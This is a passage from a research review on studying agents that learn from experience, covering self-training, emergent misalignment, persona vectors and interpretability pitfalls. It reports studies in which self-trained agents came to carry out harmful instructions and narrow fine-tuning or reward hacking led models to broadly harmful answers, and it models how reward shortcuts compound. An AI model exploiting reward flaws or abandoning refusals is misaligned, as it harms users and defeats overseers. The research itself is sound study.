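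Giving the teacher the same lessons at every step helped at first but eventually left the model worse than it started. Advice about when to finish, for example, may mislead a model that has only begun to search. In a related comparison, models from the third training cycle answered without using any tool in 63.8% of cases when the lessons stayed fixed, and in none when lessons were selected at each step.

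Selecting lessons at each step prevented the collapse, but nearly all of the gain came in the first cycle. The GAIA test has only 103 questions, so the later rise from 22.7% to 24.6% could easily be due to chance. The results show that a model can keep its gains over three cycles, but they provide little evidence that those gains compound.

Lessons that stated general principles also lasted better than records of particular cases, most of which contained names, website addresses or other details that didn't transfer to new questions.

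Chen and colleagues also favour training on the teacher's runs over training on the student's own runs with the teacher's corrections. With lessons written by DeepSeek, training on the teacher's runs took Qwen3-4B to 30.6% on WebWalkerQA in the first cycle and 33.1% in the third. Training on the student's corrected runs took it to 35.0% in the first cycle, but the score fell to 31.5% by the third. This decline was modest, and both final scores are almost twice the original 16.6%.

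The recommended method also discards the teacher's unsuccessful runs. Training on successful runs might improve a model even if the teacher had no lessons, and the published results don't include a comparison with such a teacher.

The study measured only behaviour. The training objective compares only the outputs of the teacher and student, so the student could learn to match the teacher through different internal steps. Recording both models' internal activity on the same text would show whether the student has learned to represent the task the way the teacher does when it has its notes.

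### Self-training and safety

Shao and colleagues also studied models whose weights had changed through training on their own work. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Two models trained this way were tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and their share of safe responses gradually fell. SEAgent, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions before its self-training but carried them out afterwards.

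Safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. But other kinds of fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, so an equal amount of training on ordinary data would be a useful control. The tests can't show whether the models had lost a representation of harm or still had one but no longer acted on it.

### How narrow training changes broad traits

The best-known case of broad change from narrow training is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same kind of code as material for a security course. What the model learns seems to depend on the apparent intention behind the code as well as on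 the code itself.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a preregistered set of 48.

One explanation is that training on bad advice makes the model act like a character who would give it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's features before and after such training. It found features associated with misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the effect. Steering could strengthen or weaken the misalignment, and a small amount of further training on good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

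Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, developed a way to measure such changes for a chosen trait. They found the trait's vector as researchers usually find a steering direction, by contrasting prompts that encouraged the trait, such as flattery, with prompts that discouraged it. The shift after fine-tuning is

$$\text{shift} = (\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

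where $v$ is the trait's vector and the $\bar{h}$ terms are average activations on the same inputs. Models with larger shifts generally showed more of the trait. Steering against the vector reduced the trait afterwards. Steering towards it during training could also prevent much of the shift, presumably because the weights no longer had to supply it.

### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf tested the persona explanation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, so any difference in its activations had to come from the description. For each of four topics, including code and medicine, Nadaf combined the main differences into a subspace (a small set of directions). These subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

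Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice. Without any intervention, 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout training, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. In a separate experiment, adding the persona subspace to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, while adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

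The second result is good evidence that these activations can cause broad misalignment. The first is weaker evidence because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give bad medical advice, which left it no narrow behaviour to generalise from.

Reversing the change is harder than causing it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty with a vector from the original model reduced the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method. The steered model scored higher than the original on a separate honesty test, so a loss of honesty can't be the only cause of the misaligned answers.

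The original model also influences which answers change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

### How reliable is emergent misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In three others, it appeared with only one of two random seeds. The researchers compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, so ordinary side effects of fine-tuning couldn't account for the difference between them.

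The effect doesn't strictly require a large model, since Nadaf found a strong effect in a model with 14 billion parameters after training it on bad advice. Training that model on insecure code had little effect, and led to fewer misaligned answers (1.8–5.2%) than training it on the same code presented as educational (4.5–8.0%). The kind of training data therefore seems to matter as well as size. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found substantial effects in three models after training on medical, financial and sports advice, with rates of 27–35%.

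Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned most of the coding task before they became measurably misaligned. Stopping at the last checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment preserved an average of 93% of what they had learned. Models at that checkpoint could still be slightly misaligned, because a small effect may not reach significance. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code already favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code presented as educational.

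Some reported changes may come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained this. This is a reason to be cautious about other reports of quick recovery, though those recoveries may have other causes.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models trained on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often behaved badly in different ways, so a single persona direction may not describe them all.

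### Would an agent's own work have the same effect?

An agent that learns from its own work rarely trains on thousands of uniformly bad examples. Its data will usually mix good work, mistakes and occasional shortcuts, and developers may keep only the runs that earn a high reward. This can help, but it can also multiply shortcuts that the reward fails to detect. If a share $p$ of the agent's runs use a shortcut, and the next model copies the rewarded runs exactly, the new share $p'$ is given by

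$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{r_{\text{shortcut}}}{r_{\text{proper}}} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where each $r$ is the proportion of such runs that earn the reward. If shortcuts earn it twice as often as proper work, a share of 10% grows to 18%, 31% and 47% over three cycles. Real training wouldn't copy the data exactly, but this shows how an agent could create a narrow, misleading lesson that nobody intended.

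Such a lesson might affect behaviour more broadly. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which training on reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, caused emergent misalignment even though the training data contained no harmful content. The effect was weak or absent in two of the Qwen models tested. Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more misalignment when it was spread across four topics than the topics' separate effects would suggest. This could matter for agents that do many kinds of work.

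These experiments make it plausible that self-training could change an agent's broad traits, but they don't show how often it would. Shao and colleagues found that self-trained models became less safe, but did not test whether a shift along a persona direction was the cause. Researchers could measure this shift at each checkpoint, along with refusals and answers to unrelated questions. If the shift came before the decline in safety, and steering against it restored refusals, the persona explanation would apply to self-training too.

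Like decoders, persona vectors can go out of date as training continues, so researchers should extract them again at each checkpoint. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors remained informative across training stages, but *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether its map of a model's traits still holds after fine-tuning.

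## When do neuroscience methods give wrong answers about AI systems?

Researchers can test a method by trying it on a system they already understand. One such system is the MOS 6502 microprocessor, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) work together. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip as it started three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and analysed its activity as if it came from a brain.

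The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses small circuits such as adders to change the numbers in small stores called registers. A good analysis would have pointed towards this description.

### What the analyses returned

Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" position, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. For 1,560 transistors, the damage stopped all three games. For about as many, it made no difference, and for another 186, it stopped exactly one game.

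These transistors perform simple operations such as addition and aren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist who found neurons like them might call them Donkey Kong cells. Lesions that stop different games also resemble the double dissociation described earlier. Suppose damage to one transistor blocks a carry that arises only when a sum passes 127. A game that adds large numbers while starting up will fail, and one that doesn't will run normally.

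The other analyses also found patterns.

| Analysis | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types | There is one physical type |
| Tuning curves (activity plotted against a property of the output) | A few transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
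| Average activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality (whether one region's past helps predict another's future) | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about the processing |

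Some of these findings are true, but nobody could work out from them that the chip decodes instructions or contains adders. More data wouldn't have helped, because the simulation already recorded every transistor without noise.

### Is a processor a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that brains evolved, do far more in parallel than processors, and have neurons with many more inputs than transistors. They still see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains. They also say that their lesion experiments would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running.

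A learned network also differs from the chip in where it stores its skills. The chip keeps its games in a separate memory and runs them all on the same transistors, so no transistor contains a game's rules. Training stores a network's skills in its weights, so ablation can find parts that matter for one skill, like the features whose removal blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy. But a language model is somewhat closer to the chip than a game-playing agent is, because much of what it does depends on instructions in its context. It can write code or play a character with the same weights, so an ablation result from one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

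Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who built the ForageWorld agents, argue that such agents are not too complex for neuroscience-style analysis. Researchers can record an agent's behaviour and activity in full, so if the tools can't explain the agent, they argue, the tools are of limited use for the brain. Simulated agents also provide more data than animals do, at lower cost and under tighter control.

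That is a good reason to try the methods on agents, but it doesn't show that they work. Jonas and Kording could check their results because engineers already knew how the microprocessor worked. Nobody knows in advance how a trained foraging agent chooses its route, so a plausible mistake could go unnoticed. A stricter test would apply the methods to networks in which researchers had deliberately built a mechanism, and check whether the methods find it.

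### Information the system doesn't use

The transistors tuned to brightness show how a researcher can decode information from a component that doesn't use it. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game. In an invented example, a transistor switches on 30 times per interval on the loading screen and 10 times during play, regardless of brightness. The game spends equal time in each stage. Bright pixels make up 80% of the loading screen and 20% of the picture during play. The transistor's average activity is then

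$$\text{bright: } 0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 10 = 26, \qquad \text{dark: } 0.2 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 10 = 14$$

The transistor seems to respond more strongly to bright pixels, and a decoder could predict brightness fairly well from its activity. Within either stage, though, its activity is the same for bright and dark pixels. Comparing moments from the same stage would expose the error.

Agents also go through stages, such as searching and returning, so a decoder for "the agent is close to its goal" may detect only that the agent is in its final stage. Even when the activations do encode the information, the agent may not use it. In the grid-world study described earlier, a decoder recovered a map from GPT-OSS-20B, but patching the activations one layer at a time never changed the agent's move.

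Researchers who track how an agent changes with experience should repeat both the decoding and the intervention. Suppose a decoder for the agent's goal is 90% accurate both before and after training. If ablating the direction the decoder reads changes 2% of the agent's moves before training and 30% afterwards, the agent has learned to use information it already had.

### Simple features that hide complex ones

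Analyses can go wrong when they treat the activity that varies most as the most important, as many do. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). In one experiment, a small network learned to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about each input, one that depended on a simple linear feature and one that depended on a complicated non-linear feature. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs.

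The experimenters then examined the layer just before the output. The network computed each answer as a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so the two features had similar roles there. But the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations, and the complicated one only about 5%. Most units responded to the simple feature. Even the units that carried information about the complicated one usually varied more with the simple one.

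A principal component analysis of this layer would show two clear groups based on the simple feature and almost no sign of the other feature. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also gave a misleading result. The network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the simple task, and very different from networks trained only on the complicated one. Networks trained only on the complicated task did not even look especially similar to one another.

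This is partly because networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the activity. When the experimenters trained a network on the complicated feature first, the gap between the simple and complicated features narrowed but didn't disappear. Features that were common in the training data also took up more of the activity.

Another reason is that networks can compute a complicated feature in different ways. For example, the table gives the activations of two networks, each with two hidden units, that output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on.

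| Inputs that are on | Network 1, unit A | Network 1, unit B | Network 2, unit A | Network 2, unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network 1 subtracts unit B from unit A, network 2 adds its two units, and both always give the correct answer. But network 1 responds identically to "first only" and "second only", while network 2 responds identically to "neither" and "both". Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no formula can convert either network's activations into the other's. Their RSA score is −0.79, although they do the same task.

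This matters for studies of experience because an agent may learn simple things early and complicated ones late. A late skill might add so little variance that a summary score hardly changes. In the experiment above, a decoder trained for the complicated feature would find it, since the network itself extracts it with a weighted sum, but the researcher has to think to look for it.

Lampinen and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computer's activity then reveals almost nothing about the values it is working with. This example doesn't show that trained networks hide their computations so thoroughly. However, milder biases like those in the small network also appear in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to that one network.

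### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The results appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study neural networks often make comparable mistakes.

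The paper's own demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. In each layer, the researchers tested whether the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several did at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, although the network had learned nothing. With 12 layers and 50 directions in each, for example, 600 tests would produce about 30 such results by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests removes nearly all of these chance results.

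That correction doesn't solve a second problem, which is that a decoder trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. A likely reason is that even random weights give different words different activations, so a decoder can learn that the pattern for "terrible" usually appears in bad reviews. The activations do contain information from the input, but it is the decoder that learns how that information relates to sentiment.

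The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on networks of the same design with random weights. If a researcher tests $K$ of them, a simple p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high}\}}{K + 1}$$

With 19 random networks the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. Random networks need no training, so adding more takes little compute. The size of the difference between the trained and random networks also matters. If chance is 50%, a random network scores 78% and the trained one 80%, then 28 of the trained network's 30 points above chance were there before any learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that comparing against random networks eliminated some false discoveries from decoders and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

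Training a decoder on random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, tests how much it can memorise. A careful study also needs to apply the decoder to a network with random weights, to test how much of the result depends on what the trained network learned. Both networks must process the same recorded observations, just as different checkpoints of an agent must when they are compared.

The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is still a weak test, and it also suggests comparisons with partly trained checkpoints and with networks in which only one block has random weights. In a study of experience, a checkpoint from just before the experience is the more useful comparison, because it contains everything the agent had learned by then.

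### Parts that take over from one another

Ablation can also miss a part that matters. Suppose an agent has two circuits that detect a locked door, and either is enough to make it look for a key. Ablating just one changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the agent would fail if both were ablated. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since an agent with 500 units has 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three.

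After brain damage, other regions can gradually take over a lost function. A network with frozen weights can't relearn anything, but its remaining circuits may compensate immediately for a damaged part, which researchers call the hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such backups also make explanations too easy to find. If several circuits can each produce a behaviour, a researcher may find one and report it as the mechanism. The paper cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

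An agent's context can also provide a backup. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that chose its next action from a list of those available on a web page. Its prompt also included up to three earlier steps. The researchers added random noise to the list and looked at steps where the agent had originally made a valid choice. In half of these steps, the agent had used the same page element before. It could then recover the element from its history, and the noise usually made no difference. Researchers who looked only at those steps might have concluded that the agent doesn't use the list.

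An agent can also compensate for an ablation by acting. If the ablation removes its representation of a file's contents, the agent may open the file again. Researchers should therefore measure the effect on the next action, before the agent receives any new observation, as well as on the final result.

### Failures that build up over many steps

Most successful explanations of language models concern a single output, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of agent failure. A surface-level failure is visible in the text of one action, such as a missing bracket in a command. In a trajectory-level failure, each action may look sensible, but the agent decided to do the wrong thing. In one example, an agent had to find a footballer's World Cup statistics on espn.com,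 but it searched for his name, clicked on a result and ended up on Wikipedia.

They argue that the usual methods rely on three assumptions that such failures violate:

- A few components and positions in the text produce the behaviour. An agent's decision may depend on many parts of a long history.
- The situation stays the same, so that researchers can compare a normal run with an altered one. After each action, both the context and the surroundings have changed.
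- Everything relevant happens inside the network. A website may change overnight, so that the same internal computation succeeds one day and fails the next.

The third assumption also fails for the agent's harness. If the agent doesn't follow an instruction because the harness dropped it while shortening the context, the cause is outside the network, and no recording of activations will contain it.

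The second assumption is easier to satisfy than the position paper suggests. A researcher can copy the agent at one step, change one thing in the copy's context and compare the two before either acts. To find the right step, the researcher can restart the agent many times from each point, as Kaur and colleagues did to label steps. Suppose 70% of runs from step 2 succeed but only 30% of runs from step 3 do. The action between them was probably the mistake, even if nothing visibly went wrong until step 10. With 50 runs from each point, this difference is more than four standard errors.

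Gradual failures are much harder to locate. If the success rate falls by the same 40 points over ten steps, each step lowers it by only 4. Detecting a 4-point drop at two standard errors takes over 1,000 runs from every step. The researcher must also restore the environment to the same state each time, which is possible in a simulator but not on a live website.

### Web agents that invent page elements

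Aghzal and colleagues tried the standard tools on a real failure, in which an agent chose actions that weren't available to it. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on live websites. Of its 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, 32.6% weren't on the list of available actions. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, though it could have clicked the "Shop" link.

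The researchers count any such action as a hallucination. This definition may also include simple copying errors, such as a missing bracket, which could have a different cause. They report that the invented elements often reflected a plan that didn't suit the page, and that the most common ones had labels such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find". These labels also appeared when the researchers translated the activity of the later layers into words.

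A linear decoder could predict invented actions before the model wrote anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it scored a random step that ended in an invented action above a random valid step 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers tested it on whole episodes kept out of training, which avoids one common error. However, some pages are probably harder than others, so the decoder may partly be detecting difficult pages. Comparing it with a decoder given only the step number and the length of the action list would help show how much.

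They also intervened on the model by steering it along the direction the decoder had found, strengthening attention heads, and weakening feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. The last column shows the published rates applied to the original 32.6% of invented actions.

| Intervention | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Invented actions per 100 afterwards |
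|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 32.6 |
| Steering along the decoder's direction | 85% | 7% | 9.6 |
| Strengthening all heads in layer 22 and weakening three feed-forward layers | 8.9% | 2.4% | 31.3 |
| Strengthening the ten heads with the largest measured effect and weakening three feed-forward layers | 4.4% | 3.5% | 33.5 |

Steering worked well by this measure, although an action on the list isn't necessarily useful. But when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format, the decoder's accuracy and the effect of steering both dropped substantially. The direction therefore encodes something about the prompt's format as well as the failure.

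The interventions on components barely helped. Intervening on the heads with the largest measured effect led to slightly more invented actions than doing nothing, because it broke more valid actions than it fixed invented ones. Disrupting single components could make the agent produce invalid actions, but these were usually garbled strings rather than plausible elements such as a search box. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components.

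They also tried to find which part of the prompt led the model to write "Search". Adding noise to the action list lowered the word's probability to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description lowered it to 0.67. The list evidently matters, but it is probably much longer than the description, so a fair comparison would add noise to the same number of tokens in each. Restoring the original activations in the final layer brought back nearly all of the probability. If they restored them at the position that predicts the word, this had to happen, because the output depends directly on those activations, and the result would be weak evidence about where the model makes its decision.

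Two other methods explained even less. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text produced no interpretable features related to the failure. The researchers also tried to create matched pairs of runs by removing the action the agent had originally chosen. Only 38% of these removals led to an invented action. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the altered and original runs 28% of the time, so the researchers could no longer compare the runs step by step.

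The tools could predict the failure and often prevent it, but they couldn't explain why the model selected a search box that wasn't there. The study also doesn't fully test the position paper's claim about trajectories. It applied its decoders and interventions to one step at a time, and an invented element is visible in a single action. The plan behind that action may have formed over several earlier steps, but the study didn't trace it back to them.

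### What closed weights do to the evidence

Most deployed frontier agents have closed weights, so outside researchers can't run these experiments on them, though they can check whether the behaviour is the same. Aghzal and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models also invented page elements when they had only a few types of action available. This check isn't enough, because models can behave identically but work differently, as the two small networks in the table above do.

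Interpretability researchers often hope that similar features and circuits recur in different models, which they call universality. Some results support this, such as the similar Assistant Axis in three open models. Other results depend on model size. The direction for truth reversed during conversations in the larger Gemma models but changed little in the smallest. Adding the memory direction had a clear effect in one Qwen model but hardly any in a smaller one. Each comparison was within one model family, and a closed frontier model may differ from an open one in design and training as well as size. Aghzal and colleagues add that nobody knows whether a planning circuit in a web agent would also appear in a coding agent.

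Testing a few open models doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that a finding holds in all three models that a researcher tries. Even if these were a random sample of all models, the true share with that property could be as low as

$$0.05^{1/3} \approx 37\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, because researchers choose models that are public and small enough to run, so the real uncertainty is greater.

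Developers can record the internal activity of their own models, as Anthropic has done with Claude, but outsiders can't repeat those recordings. Outsiders can still use open models to make predictions about closed ones. For example, if a closed web agent also recovers page elements from its history, scrambling the action list should cause more errors when the history is missing. Anyone with ordinary access could test this by changing the prompt. A correct prediction would make a shared mechanism more likely, though another mechanism could produce the same errors.
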